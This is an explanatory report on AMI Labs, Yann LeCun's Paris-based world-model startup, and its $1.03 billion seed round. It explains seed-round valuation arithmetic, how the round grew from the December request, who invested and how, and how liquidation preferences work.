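# AMI Labs' $1.03 billion seed round and how it compares with other AI rounds

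## What is AMI Labs, and what is a seed round?

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, is an artificial intelligence research company based in Paris, with offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Yann LeCun, previously chief AI scientist at Meta, founded it at the end of 2025 with a group mostly from Meta. On 10 March 2026, AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million) in its seed round, the usual name for a young company's first substantial sale of shares to outsiders. Most seed rounds raise a few million dollars. AMI Labs had about a dozen employees at the time and no product.

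### LeCun's break with Meta

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their research on neural networks underlies most AI today, including the systems that LeCun now criticises. He joined Meta in 2013 to found its research laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). He spent twelve years at Meta, five as the laboratory's director and seven as chief AI scientist (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*).

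By 2025 Meta's priorities had moved away from LeCun's. In June 2025 the company reorganised its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, in charge. Paul and Rooprai (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun’s AMI raises US$1.03 billion*, described the change as part of a growing push into large language models (LLMs). An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and writes by doing so repeatedly.

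LeCun told WIRED, in an interview for *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, that he left Meta because it had to catch up with its rivals on LLMs, which did not interest him. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he could pursue his own line of research "faster, cheaper, and better" outside the company. He had also come to think that the best customers for this research would be other businesses, whereas Meta mainly serves consumers. Meta did not invest in AMI Labs, although LeCun said the two companies were discussing a collaboration.

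LeCun announced his departure from Meta in November 2025 and left at the end of December, though press reports differ on the date. Smith wrote that LeCun confirmed the departure on 18 November, and several outlets accordingly say he left that month. But Reuters' *Meta’s Yann LeCun targets $3.5 billion valuation for new AI startup* (2025), published on 18 December, still described him as Meta's outgoing chief scientist, who had said the month before that he would leave at the end of the year.

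### The case against language models

LeCun told WIRED that the idea of extending LLMs until they reach human-level intelligence was "complete nonsense". His statement to Reuters, as Paul and Rooprai reported it, was that methods that predict the next word or pixel will not by themselves produce broadly capable agents. This milder claim leaves room for an LLM as one part of a larger system, but that is hard to reconcile with what he told WIRED unless the other parts provide most of the intelligence.

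His reasons are the same in both cases. He thinks human reasoning rests mostly on familiarity with the physical world and comparatively little on language. He argues that a system that learns only from digital data lacks that familiarity, and that LLMs also do not plan ahead. He did tell WIRED that LLMs were becoming very good at writing code and would probably have many more uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disagree with him on the larger question and expect bigger and better-trained LLMs to eventually match or exceed human intelligence.

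AMI Labs is building world models, which are AI systems that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of their own actions. LeCun's design for these systems, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel or word.

The company's technical argument for this approach is narrower than LeCun's remarks in interviews. On its website, AMI Labs grants that generative systems, which learn by predicting the future of their data in full, have been "astonishingly successful" with language. It argues that they do badly with data from cameras and other sensors because they try to predict all of it, even though the data is continuous and noisy and much of it is unpredictable.

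AMI Labs could build a good business on that narrower claim even if LeCun turned out to be wrong about LLMs. One of his examples is a model of an aircraft engine, which a manufacturer could use to cut emissions or improve reliability. The manufacturer would need sound predictions from sensor readings, whether or not another company's chatbot had reached human-level intelligence. AMI's long-term aim depends much more on LeCun being right about LLMs. He told WIRED that the company eventually intends to develop a "universal world model" as the basis of a generally intelligent system for any industry. That aim would lose much of its purpose if a rival built such a system first with language models.

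### The founders

LeCun chairs the company but does not run it day to day, and he remains a professor at New York University. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, a former Meta engineer who later founded Nabla, a French start-up that makes software for writing up doctors' consultations. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), a copy of AMI's press release on an investor's website, lists six founders with their posts. WIRED reported most of their previous jobs.

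| Founder | Post at AMI Labs | Previous post |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Executive chairman | Chief AI scientist, Meta |
| Alexandre LeBrun | Chief executive | Chief executive, Nabla |
| Saining Xie | Chief science officer | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Pascale Fung | Chief research and innovation officer | Senior director of AI research, Meta |
| Michael Rabbat | Vice-president of world models | Director of research science, Meta |
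| Laurent Solly | Chief operating officer | Vice-president for Europe, Meta |

The company's website also lists a seventh team member, Min Lin, without a title. According to Smith, the plan in December 2025 was for LeBrun to stay on at Nabla as chairman and chief AI scientist, and for Nabla to have first access to AMI's technology.

Three of the six hold science or research posts, and LeCun is also a scientist. LeBrun told the New York Times that the company would work much like a research lab, trying untested ideas, and would move into products later.

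### How old was the company, and how many people worked there?

Press accounts disagree on how old AMI was when it announced the round on 10 March 2026, mostly because they count from different events. The founders registered the company on 15 December 2025, 85 days earlier, so Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) was correct to call it "not yet three months old". Hawley (2026), in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion*, wrote of four months, counting from LeCun's exit from Meta, but that figure is right only if the count starts at the November announcement. Tech.eu's *Yann LeCun’s Paris-based AI world model startup raises more than $1BN* called it "less than six months old", which is correct but less precise.

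The New York Times gave the lowest figure, describing AMI Labs as only a month old in a report that ran in India as DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. That cannot be the time since registration, and the article does not explain the figure. The reporter may have counted from when the team began work, since Smith had written in December that the company would set up its Paris headquarters early in the new year.

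The headcount of 12 comes mainly from the same New York Times report. heise online's *World model instead of LLM* repeated the number and credited the newspaper. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reported "about a dozen" employees across the four cities and named AMI Labs and the Financial Times as its sources, so the figure does not seem to depend on one reporter. AMI's press release contains no headcount. It is also unclear whether the 12 include the founders, who would then make up half the staff.

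### How a start-up sells shares

A new company seldom has the revenue or property a bank would want before lending, so it raises money by selling shares in stages. The seed round comes first, though some companies hold a smaller "pre-seed" round before it, and usually pays for building a first version of a product or finding out whether an idea works. Later rounds are named by letter (Series A, then B, C and so on), and each tends to be larger than the last because the company has more to show. Raising money in stages lets investors avoid putting in all the money while the risk is highest, and founders who make progress can sell later shares at a better price.

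Every round depends on the amount of new money and the pre-money valuation, which is what the company and its new investors agree the company is worth before that money arrives. Adding the new money to the pre-money valuation gives the post-money valuation. Dividing the new money by the post-money valuation gives the share sold, which is the part of the company that the new investors own.

In a made-up example, a company's founders hold all 8 million of its shares. Investors agree to a pre-money valuation of €8 million, or €1 per share, and put in €2 million. The company issues them 2 million new shares, bringing the total to 10 million. The post-money valuation is €10 million, and the investors own 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. (Dividing by the pre-money valuation, a common mistake, would give 25%.) The founders' ownership falls from 100% to 80%, which investors call dilution. Their stake is still worth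 €8 million on paper because the company now has an extra €2 million in the bank.

Suppose the company does well and a year later sells another 20% in a Series A, raising €10 million at a pre-money valuation of €40 million. The sale dilutes existing shareholders by a fifth, so the seed investors' stake falls from 20% to 16%. But 16% of a company worth €50 million is €8 million, four times what they paid. If the company does badly instead, there might be no Series A, and the seed investors would probably lose their €2 million.

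News reports often give "the valuation" without specifying whether it is pre-money or post-money. The difference equals the amount raised, so it is very large in a very large round. Tech.eu and the New York Times both reported a $3.5 billion valuation for AMI without specifying which kind it was. Bloomberg specified that this figure excluded the money raised, and the press release also gives it as the pre-money valuation.

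Both figures come from negotiation rather than from a set of accounts. With no sales to go by, the parties bargain over how much money the company needs and what share of the company the founders will give up, and these two numbers determine the valuation. *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026) describes this link using data from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups. The median share sold in a US seed round has stayed between 19% and 20%, close to its historical level, while rounds have grown. If the invented company above wanted €4 million instead of €2 million and its founders still refused to sell more than 20%, its post-money valuation would have to be €20 million instead of €10 million, even though its prospects had not changed. Andy Triedman of the investment firm Theory Ventures told Dowd that this was why prices had been rising,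 and that some of them were "irrational or hard to justify".

### What a normal seed round looks like

Crowdfund Insider's *European VC Valuations Surge in Early 2026* (2026) reports medians from PitchBook, a company that collects data on private investment. In the first quarter of 2026, the median European pre-seed or seed round was €2.0 million, at a median pre-money valuation of €6.0 million. These medians had risen over the year by 31.5% and 17.6%, respectively. AMI Labs raised about 445 times the median amount at about 500 times the median valuation. Including pre-seed rounds lowers the medians somewhat, but far too little to matter in a comparison on this scale.

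American seed rounds are slightly larger. *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) puts the median for the first half of 2026 at $3.0 million, compared with $19.4 million for a Series A, $40 million for a Series B, $74 million for a Series C and $150 million for a Series D or later. AMI's first round was almost seven times the American median for a Series D or later, a stage companies generally reach after years in business. Its pre-money valuation was also well above the median for that stage, which was about $2.0 billion.

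Most of the money no longer goes to the ordinary start-ups that medians describe. Stanford and colleagues found that rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of the $412.7 billion that investors put into US start-ups in those six months. They also warned against taking the headline figures for such rounds too literally, because many of the largest are paid in instalments or include money that investors had promised earlier. The published valuation is usually based on the highest price anyone paid, and some investors may have paid less.

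No rule limits the size of a seed round. The term describes a round's place in a company's sequence of funding rounds, and AMI's qualifies because it was the first substantial sale of shares by a company without a product. LeCun called it a seed round when he announced the deal. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (Rajan and Allaway, 2026) lists Europe's ten largest venture deals of the quarter, and AMI's is the only one labeled "Seed".

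## How did a request for €500 million become a round of €890 million?

In December 2025 AMI Labs was asking investors for €500 million. About twelve weeks later it announced that it had raised €890 million, 78% more. The reported valuation stayed near €3 billion, so investors received about 23% of the company instead of 14%.

### The December request

The founders set up the company on 15 December as PengyouCo SAS, with €10,000 of share capital, according to *6 milestones*, part of The French Tech Journal's AMI tracker. Such share capital is a legal formality and has little to do with what a company is worth. The company took the name Advanced Machine Intelligence in January.

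Three days after the registration, the Financial Times cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that LeCun was in talks to raise €500 million at a valuation of about €3 billion. Briefly's *Meta's Yann LeCun Targets 3bn Valuation for New AI Start-Up*, a digest of the article, said the talks were at an early stage and the formal announcement would come in January. Reuters converted the sum to $586 million and added that such a high valuation before launch could feed fears of an AI bubble.

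Much of the other December coverage goes back to this article. heise's *Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun* and TechCrunch's *Yann LeCun confirms his new ‘world model’ startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation* both credited the Financial Times for the €3 billion figure. TechCrunch's headline gives more than $5 billion, but its text gives €3 billion, or about $3.5 billion. The higher number is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier rumour.

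The €500 million request is better supported than the €3 billion valuation reported for December, because it appears in AMI's own pitch deck. The deck, a set of slides for possible investors, is dated December 2025 and marked confidential, and is now on The French Tech Journal's tracker. One slide reads "We're raising a 500m€ round". The deck's text gives no valuation, so the €3 billion figure rests on the newspaper's sources.

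### How AMI presented itself to investors

The first slides of AMI's deck, *Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2025), list what human-level intelligence would take, including an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, long chains of reasoning and the ability to plan complex actions. The last slide invites investors to help build such intelligence "to elevate humanity".

In between, AMI made the case against large language models in its broad form. It granted that current AI is useful for generating text and images, for retrieving information, and for reasoning about well-defined problems such as mathematics and coding. It then told investors that LLMs are "fundamentally limited and will not deliver human-level intelligence". It listed uses for which they would not work:

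- personal assistants that respond in real time to what they see and hear
- general-purpose robots
- agents that can take on new tasks without prior training
- industrial processes that depend on sensor data
- any system that has to be controllable and safe

This claim goes well beyond the argument on AMI's website, which is mainly about data from cameras and other sensors. The broader claim suits a fundraising document, since a company that makes better models of factory equipment has a much smaller potential market than one that replaces the leading approach to AI. AMI gave its mission as becoming "the main provider of intelligent systems worldwide". But the broader claim also means that an investor who believed the deck was betting against OpenAI and Anthropic, not only on a part of the market they had neglected.

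AMI cited four research projects as evidence that world models work: DINO-World Model, V-JEPA 2, Navigation World Model and VL-JEPA. According to the deck, DINO-World Model lets a system plan actions in situations it wasn't specifically trained for, and V-JEPA 2 learns from video without human labels and shows signs of intuitive physics. The work behind the projects began before the company existed. These research results are a reason to trust the founders as scientists, but they are much weaker evidence that the founders can turn the research into something customers will pay for.

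The deck describes a business plan in three stages. AMI would first work as a research laboratory, building a model called AMI Video, then sign multi-year agreements with industrial partners who would supply data and try out the technology, and finally sell products. It would earn income from transferring technology to the partners and from licensing, first to businesses and later to consumers. The deck's text contains no sales forecast and no dates for the stages.

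AMI also had to explain why investors should prefer it to other companies working on world models, a term it called a buzzword in its deck. It named Google DeepMind's Genie, Runway's GWM-1 and Wayve's GAIA, among others, and argued that most rivals use world models to generate content such as game scenery or artificial driving footage, while AMI wanted to use them as a "predictive brain" for choosing actions. It criticized the driving models for learning only from videos taken by cars, and said some of the other systems were extremely expensive to run.

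The team slide shows LeCun, LeBrun, Saining Xie, Michael Rabbat, Pascale Fung and Min Lin, who is listed as head of the Singapore office. Laurent Solly, who became chief operating officer, is missing. He may have joined later or may not yet have been ready to be named. Below the portraits, AMI promised an "initial technical staff of 25 engineers and researchers" from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. In March, however, heise online and others reported that AMI had twelve employees, so the 25 most likely included people who had agreed to join but had not yet started.

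Nobody could have calculated a price of €3 billion from these slides. They contain no revenue and no budget beyond three milestones for the money, from computing infrastructure to first industrial partnerships. The slides mainly describe the founders, their earlier research and a theory about where AI is going.

### From the January talks to the March announcement

In late January, Chang and Hsiao reported for the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, in *AMI Labs in talks for EUR3 billion valuation*, that the company was still negotiating at a valuation of around €3 billion ($3.52 billion).

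In January, TechCrunch's *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup*, citing Bloomberg, listed three venture capital firms in talks (Cathay Innovation, Greycroft and Hiro Capital) and four other potential investors (20VC, Bpifrance, Daphni and HV Capital). All seven eventually took part, according to The French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer*. Four of them became co-leads, the investors who together negotiate a round's terms. The fifth co-lead was Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment office, which was not in the January report.

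The earliest dated commitment on that list, also from January, came from Briac Lescure, a French entrepreneur. The French Tech Journal calls it an angel investment, meaning he put in his own money, and treats it as separate from the investment by Daphni, where he is a venture partner.

One investor may have committed earlier. In its article on the December news, heise wrote that Nick Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs, had already invested. But the French Tech Journal identifies Clegg as a general partner at Hiro Capital and does not include him among the 38 individuals it lists. heise may have mistaken Hiro's interest for a personal investment by Clegg. If so, and if heise was right about the timing, Hiro, one of the eventual co-leads, had committed before the end of 2025.

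On 10 March, AMI announced in *Official launch* (2026) that it had raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million, from the five co-leads and many other investors. The Financial Times had expected the launch in January. The law firm Jones Day advised AMI on both its formation and the financing, according to the firm's *Advanced Machine Intelligence raises record $1.03 billion financing round* (2026).

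### How much of the company did investors buy?

If the €3 billion valuation reported in December was pre-money, AMI was offering 14.3% of the company (500 ÷ 3,500). In March it sold 22.9% (890 ÷ 3,890). The dollar figures give 22.7% (1.03 ÷ 4.53), and the difference comes from rounding.

The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory* reports that AMI had one million shares in December. If it still had one million just before the round, each would be worth €3,000 at a pre-money valuation of €3 billion. AMI would then have had to issue about 167,000 new shares to raise €500 million, or about 297,000 to raise €890 million. The existing shareholders' million shares would be worth €3 billion on paper in both cases, but they would make up 85.7% of the company after the smaller round and 77.1% after the larger one. The extra €390 million therefore reduced their ownership by 8.6 percentage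 points.

It is uncertain whether the December figure was pre-money. Reuters wrote that the deal "would value the AI firm at about 3 billion euros", and Briefly's version of the Financial Times report is no more specific. Journalists use such wording for both types of valuation. If the €3 billion already included the new money, the pre-money valuation was €2.5 billion, the share on offer was 16.7%, and the price rose by 20% between December and March. The December and March figures match if the December one was pre-money, but this is weak evidence that it was, because a 20% increase during the negotiations would not have been surprising.

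The March valuation is much more certain. Bloomberg, the press release, and Paul and Rooprai all gave it as pre-money, as did EU-Startups' *Beyond LLMs* (2026), which put it at €3 billion. Some coverage nevertheless treated $3.5 billion as the company's value after the round. One press summary collected by The French Tech Journal describes AMI as valued at that sum "after closing" the round. Taken literally, this would mean that investors had bought 29.4% of the company, which is too high.

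| Reading of the figures | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December request, if €3 billion was pre-money | €500 million | €3.0 billion | €3.5 billion | 14.3% |
| December request, if €3 billion was post-money | €500 million | €2.5 billion | €3.0 billion | 16.7% |
| March round, in euros | €890 million | €3.0 billion | €3.89 billion | 22.9% |
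| March round, in dollars | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.53 billion | 22.7% |
| March round, if $3.5 billion were post-money (incorrect) | $1.03 billion | $2.47 billion | $3.5 billion | 29.4% |

The share of the company that AMI sold was fairly ordinary for a seed round. The median American seed round sells between 19% and 20%, according to the Carta data described earlier. AMI first offered somewhat less than that and ended up selling somewhat more. To raise €890 million by selling the original 14.3%, it would have needed a pre-money valuation of about €5.3 billion.

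### How fast did the round close, and was it full?

AMI filed documents with the French authorities after the round. Based on these filings, the French Tech Journal's *AMI* (2026), published on 19 March, reported that the company closed its fundraising in two and a half weeks and filled about 94% of the round. It described the shortfall as "most likely for technical reasons".

The two and a half weeks probably cover only the last, formal stage, in which investors sign the documents and pay for their shares. The whole effort took longer, since the Financial Times reported talks 82 days before the announcement and Lescure's investment dates from January. Two and a half weeks is still quick for a round with at least 67 investors, each of whom had paperwork to complete.

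The 94% is harder to interpret because it is not public what it is a percentage of. A company usually authorises a maximum number of new shares, then issues as many as investors pay for. If investors paid €890 million, AMI had authorised up to about €947 million. But if €890 million was the maximum, investors had paid about €837 million at the time of the filings, and the announcement on 10 March included money that investors had not yet paid.

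The difference has little effect on the price. On the second reading, investors would have owned 21.8% of the company instead of 22.9%, at least until the rest of the money came in. A gap of 6% also doesn't suggest that AMI had trouble finding investors, since even the lower total is two-thirds more than it asked for in December. A late bank transfer or an investor's unfinished internal approval could explain the gap.

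### Why did the round grow?

The larger round suggests strong demand, as do the number of investors and the fact that all seven firms named in January invested. But strong demand alone should also have raised the valuation, as it has in ordinary seed rounds. AMI's valuation either stayed the same or, if the December figure was post-money, rose by a fifth. In both cases, the share of the company sold rose by more than a third.

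There are at least two possible explanations. The founders may have preferred more money to a higher valuation. A very high price in the first round can cause trouble later, because new investors may refuse to pay more, which leaves early investors with no gain. Selling a larger share was also less of a sacrifice for AMI's founders than for most, since The French Tech Journal found that they kept firm control of the company. Alternatively, the lead investors may have been unwilling to go above €3 billion, in which case there was plenty of demand at that price but perhaps not much above it. The two explanations have different implications for whether AMI was cheap or expensive, and public information isn't enough to tell which is right.

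LeBrun says AMI could choose its investors. This is plausible, and several of them had existing ties to the founders. LeCun was an adviser to Hiro Capital, and Julien Codorniou of 20VC had known LeBrun for about twenty years and had backed Nabla. But being able to choose investors explains who got into the round better than it explains why the round grew, since a company with too many willing investors can also keep to its original target and turn the rest away. The ties also make the price slightly weaker evidence of what outsiders thought of AMI, because some investors already had a high regard for its founders.

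The many individual investors cannot account for much of the increase either. One of them, Maxime Verschoor, usually puts between €100,000 and €200,000 into a startup. Thirty people investing €200,000 each would supply €6 million, less than 2% of the additional €390 million. Nearly all of the increase must have come from funds, large companies and a few very rich individuals.

There is little sign that AMI raised more because it needed more money than it had first thought. The December deck already included the four offices, the AMI Video model and the industrial partnerships, and the company described much the same aims in March. Its staff was, if anything, smaller than the deck had led investors to expect. AMI has not published a revised budget that would explain the 78% increase. The €500 million looks more like the minimum the founders thought they could start with, in which case the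 rest pays for more computing power or more time.

A laboratory that expects to do research before it sells anything has good reason to want that time, because it will have to live on its first round for longer than most start-ups do and cannot count on getting the same terms again. In December, Reuters and Smith were already writing about a possible AI bubble. If the founders shared that worry, taking €890 million while investors were offering it would have been the cautious choice, even though it meant selling another 8.6% of the company. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits the unchanged price better than a sudden rise in costs does.

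## Who invested, and how much control did they get?

By 19 March, The French Tech Journal had found 67 investors in AMI's seed round. It raised its count to 89 as more names came out over the following months, though its categories (12 corporate investors, 27 venture capital firms and 48 individuals) add up to 87. Fewer people made separate decisions to invest, because some of the investors listed are connected. For example, the list includes both Jeff Bezos and Bezos Expeditions, as well as several venture capitalists alongside their own firms.

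Hiro Capital has disclosed that it invested about €50 million, and SBVA, a Seoul investment firm, has disclosed that it invested €30 million. Together they supplied 9% of the round. The names of the investors who supplied the other €810 million are public, but the amount each one invested is not.

| Type of investor | Main names |
|---|---|
| Co-leads | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital, Bezos Expeditions |
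| Operating companies | Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, Sea, Dassault, Publicis, ZEBOX Ventures |
| State-linked investors | Temasek, Bpifrance |
| French family money | Association Familiale Mulliez, Artémis, Aglaé |
| Other funds | SBVA, Alpha Intelligence Capital, Eurazeo, Daphni, 20VC, firstminute capital, C4 Ventures |
| Individuals | Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel, Mark Cuban, Jim Breyer, Tim and Rosemary Berners-Lee |

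Meta, where all six founders had worked at some point, did not invest.

In its announcement, AMI named the co-leads first, then ten "long-term global investors and strategic backers", then a group with "significant participation". This order probably doesn't reflect cheque size, since AMI left out Daphni, which the French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer* describes as the second-largest French institutional investor.

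### The five co-leads

Cathay Innovation is a Paris firm that manages more than €2.5 billion and introduces the start-ups it backs to large corporations. Greycroft is based in New York and HV Capital in Munich. Hiro Capital, based in London and Luxembourg, began in 2018 by backing video game studios and now also invests in robotics, space and defence. Bezos Expeditions invests Jeff Bezos's own fortune.

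In Tech.eu's *Hiro Capital boss on LeCun, Clegg, and AI investing* (2026), Hiro's managing partner, Luke Alvarez, disclosed that the firm invested €50 million. That is the most Hiro's new fund will put into one company, but it bought only 1.3% of AMI (€50 million ÷ €3.89 billion) and made up 5.6% of the round. If all five co-leads had invested the same amount, they would have supplied €250 million, or 28% of the round. Either some of the others paid much more than Hiro, or most of the money came from investors who didn't lead the round.

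AMI was the first investment from this fund, which Hiro was still raising. A famous first investment helps such a fund attract more investors, even if the shares never rise. Alvarez also told Tech.eu that AI entrepreneurs wanted to work with Hiro because of LeCun.

The co-leads differ in how much of LeCun's argument they accept. In *Investing in AMI*, Settle and Deveney (2026) gave Greycroft's reasons, which are close to the narrow case on AMI's website about data from the physical world. They described world models as extending the progress of recent AI and said their conviction came mostly from the team. HV Capital's *World Models* goes further and calls AMI a bet that language models' lack of real-world experience is a fundamental rather than temporary limitation. Alvarez said Hiro saw little opportunity in backing new competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, a judgement about the market that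 doesn't require LeCun to be right about the science.

### Earlier ties to the founders

Several investors already knew Alexandre LeBrun through Nabla, his medical software company. Cathay Innovation had backed Nabla from its early days. In a statement on Cathay Innovation's website, the firm's chief executive, Denis Barrier, said of the first discussion about AMI that "it wasn't a pitch". HV Capital had also invested in Nabla, as had LeCun before he became LeBrun's chairman.

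Hiro was connected to AMI through its partner Nick Clegg, an old friend of LeCun and a former colleague at Meta. LeCun joined the firm's advisory board in December 2025, the month the founders registered AMI. Alvarez said this relationship gave Hiro an "early heads up" that LeCun was leaving to start a company. Hiro Capital (2026) noted that Laurent Solly, AMI's chief operating officer, is on the same board. LeCun and Pascale Fung also advise Alpha Intelligence Capital, another investor, so half of AMI's founders advise funds that bought its shares.

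Advisers to a venture fund usually help it find and judge companies but don't decide what it buys, and there is no evidence of anything improper here. But a fund that values LeCun's name has a reason not to bargain hard with him. Greycroft has disclosed no such tie, and Settle and Deveney wrote about meeting LeBrun as if they were getting to know him. Greycroft's decision to co-lead is therefore better evidence of how AMI looked to an outsider than Cathay's or Hiro's is.

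### What the operating companies want

Nvidia, Samsung and the other operating companies are strategic investors, which invest partly for access to technology, customers or suppliers. AMI told investors in December that it would look for industrial partners to supply data and try out its models, and several of these shareholders are obvious candidates. Toyota makes cars and robots. Toyota Ventures published a post connecting its investment to AMI's work on physical AI, according to The French Tech Journal. Dassault's businesses include military and civil aircraft, and one of LeCun's examples was a model of an aircraft engine. ZEBOX Ventures belongs to the shipping group CMA CGM, which could benefit from better predictions of how goods move through ports.

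Nvidia has a different interest, since it sells the processors that most AI companies use to train their models. If AMI buys Nvidia's chips, some of the investment returns to Nvidia as revenue, and a successful AMI would persuade more factories and robot makers to buy chips. Sea, the Singapore company behind the Shopee online marketplace, previously employed Min Lin, who now runs AMI's Singapore office. The investment by Publicis, an advertising group, is harder to explain, because advertising depends mostly on the language and images that AMI says existing AI handles well.

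SBVA invests on behalf of other companies and wants to connect businesses with AMI. SBVA (2026) took its €30 million from three funds, one of them new, whose backers include the online retailer Coupang and the industrial group Doosan. It plans to arrange trials of AMI's technology at large Korean companies and to give the robotics and manufacturing start-ups it owns early access. Its stake is about 0.8% of AMI (€30 million ÷ €3,890 million). Any profit on a share of that stake would matter far less to a manufacturer the size of Doosan than getting a useful technology before its competitors.

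A small shareholding doesn't by itself give a company any right to AMI's models. That would take a separate contract, and no investor has announced an exclusive one. AMI has good reason to refuse exclusive deals, because it wants to sell to every industry, and other carmakers would be wary of a supplier that had promised its best work to Toyota.

### State-linked and family money

Singapore's government owns Temasek, and Bpifrance is France's public investment bank. Both want a return, but their governments also gain if AMI, which has offices in both countries, hires researchers and works with local industry. Some state money may also have come indirectly through Shorooq, an Abu Dhabi firm that joined the round. Its backers include Mubadala and ADQ, two Abu Dhabi state investors, and the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

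Families behind some of France's largest companies also invested. The backers include the Mulliez family, which owns the retailers Auchan and Decathlon; Artémis, the holding company of the Pinault family, which controls the luxury group Kering; and Aglaé, which has links to Kering's rival LVMH. An investor at 1st Kind, the Peugeot family's venture business, announced that the firm had taken part too.

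A venture fund typically has to return its investors' money after about ten years, so it will eventually press for a sale or a stock market listing. Family holdings, such as that of a family that has owned supermarkets for two generations, can wait longer. This suits AMI, which has promised research first and products later, without giving dates.

### Why small funds and individuals joined

The round also included funds that normally invest in far smaller companies. One was firstminute capital, a $500 million London fund. Michael Stothard of firstminute wrote in *Why we backed Yann Lecun's $1B seed round* that the firm usually backs founders who are raising $2–3 million for the first time. His first reason for joining this round was personal, since the firm had backed Nabla at its pre-seed round and had known LeCun for years. He also liked the idea of a world-leading technology company built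 in Europe, and he agreed with LeCun that language models can't do what a cat does when it stalks a mouse.

To show how much was at stake, Stothard cited Nvidia's estimate that physical AI is a $100 trillion market. That figure is not far below the world's annual economic output, and Nvidia both sells chips for physical AI and owns part of AMI, so the estimate is very weak evidence of what AMI could earn.

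Firstminute hasn't disclosed how much it invested, but any small fund would find it hard to make a large multiple on AMI. Suppose a fund puts €1 million into a median European seed round, where a company worth €6 million raises €2 million. The fund gets 12.5% of the company and, ignoring later dilution, makes ten times its money if the company reaches €80 million. The same €1 million buys 0.026% of AMI, which would have to be worth €38.9 billion for the fund to make the same return. A fund that accepts this either expects AMI to become one of Europe's most valuable companies or also wants something else, such as a well-known name in its portfolio and a closer connection to the founders.

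C4 Ventures, which made AMI the second investment of its third fund, said it invested partly because it believes in European champions. HV Capital also presented world models as Europe's chance to counterbalance the US and Asia. These arguments appeal to the public bodies and European companies that often invest in such funds, so they have some commercial value even if AMI never becomes a champion.

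Most of the individual investors are French founders and venture capitalists, and some came in through friends. Simon Dawlat, who runs the software company Batch, introduced Adrien Aumont, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site KissKissBankBank. Aumont called AMI Labs his biggest investment as a business angel. Investors like these supply little of the money, but they can help a new company hire and find its first customers in France. Famous investors, such as former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, bring publicity.

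### How European is the money?

The disclosed amounts show only that firms based in Europe supplied between 5.6% and 96.6% of the round. Hiro, a European firm, invested €50 million, and SBVA, a Korean firm, invested €30 million.

Three of the five co-leads are European, as are 6 of the 11 corporate investors and 13 of the 22 venture firms in the French Tech Journal's explorer, if Cathay counts as French. Another four venture firms are listed as "global". This tally gives only a rough impression, because Resonance, a small Paris fund, counts as much as Bezos Expeditions, and the richest investors on the list are mostly American or Asian. The four venture firms that the French Tech Journal added later are all from the San Francisco area.

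A firm's location also doesn't show where its money comes from. Alvarez said that sovereign wealth funds were interested in Hiro's new fund but wouldn't name any of the fund's investors. AMI's investors are largely European, but that doesn't establish that most of the €890 million came from Europe.

### What protects the investors?

The French Tech Journal reported that AMI's filings give investors standard protections. Several of the leading American and European investors had their own lawyers, from the firm Gide, advising them on the deal.

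The best-known protection in venture deals is the liquidation preference, which lets investors recover their money before the founders receive anything when a company is sold or closed. With a "1x" preference, they recover the amount they invested. AMI's investors probably have a liquidation preference, because nearly all venture deals include one, but neither they nor the company has confirmed it.

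Investors insist on this because, without it, earlier shareholders could take much of their money if the company closed. AMI's founders set up the company with €10,000, and outsiders then put in €890 million for 22.9% of the shares. If the founders closed AMI the next day and everyone divided the cash according to their shares, the earlier shareholders would leave with about €686 million of the investors' money.

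The preference also matters in a disappointing sale. If a buyer paid $1.03 billion for AMI, the new investors would get $234 million from a 22.7% stake alone, but the full $1.03 billion with a 1x preference. SBVA would get back its €30 million instead of about €7 million. The table assumes that AMI has no debts and has sold no more shares, and that investors can take either their preference or their percentage, whichever is worth more.

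| Sale price | Investors, by percentage alone | Investors, with a 1x preference | Founders and other holders, with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $114 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $1.03 billion | $234 million | $1.03 billion | $0 |
| $2 billion | $455 million | $1.03 billion | $970 million |
| $4.53 billion | $1.03 billion | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $2.27 billion | $2.27 billion | $7.73 billion |

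The preference makes no difference if the company sells for more than $4.53 billion, its post-money valuation. Below that price, it gives investors and founders different interests. Investors would receive $1.03 billion from a sale at either $2 billion or $4 billion, so they might prefer a quick sale at the lower price to a long wait for the higher one. The founders would get $970 million at the lower price and almost $3 billion at the higher. They would get nothing from a sale under $1.03 billion, so they would have little reason to sell. Some investors negotiate a stronger version, called a participating preference, which lets them take their money back and also share in the rest. With that version, AMI's investors would get about $1.25 billion from a $2 billion sale.

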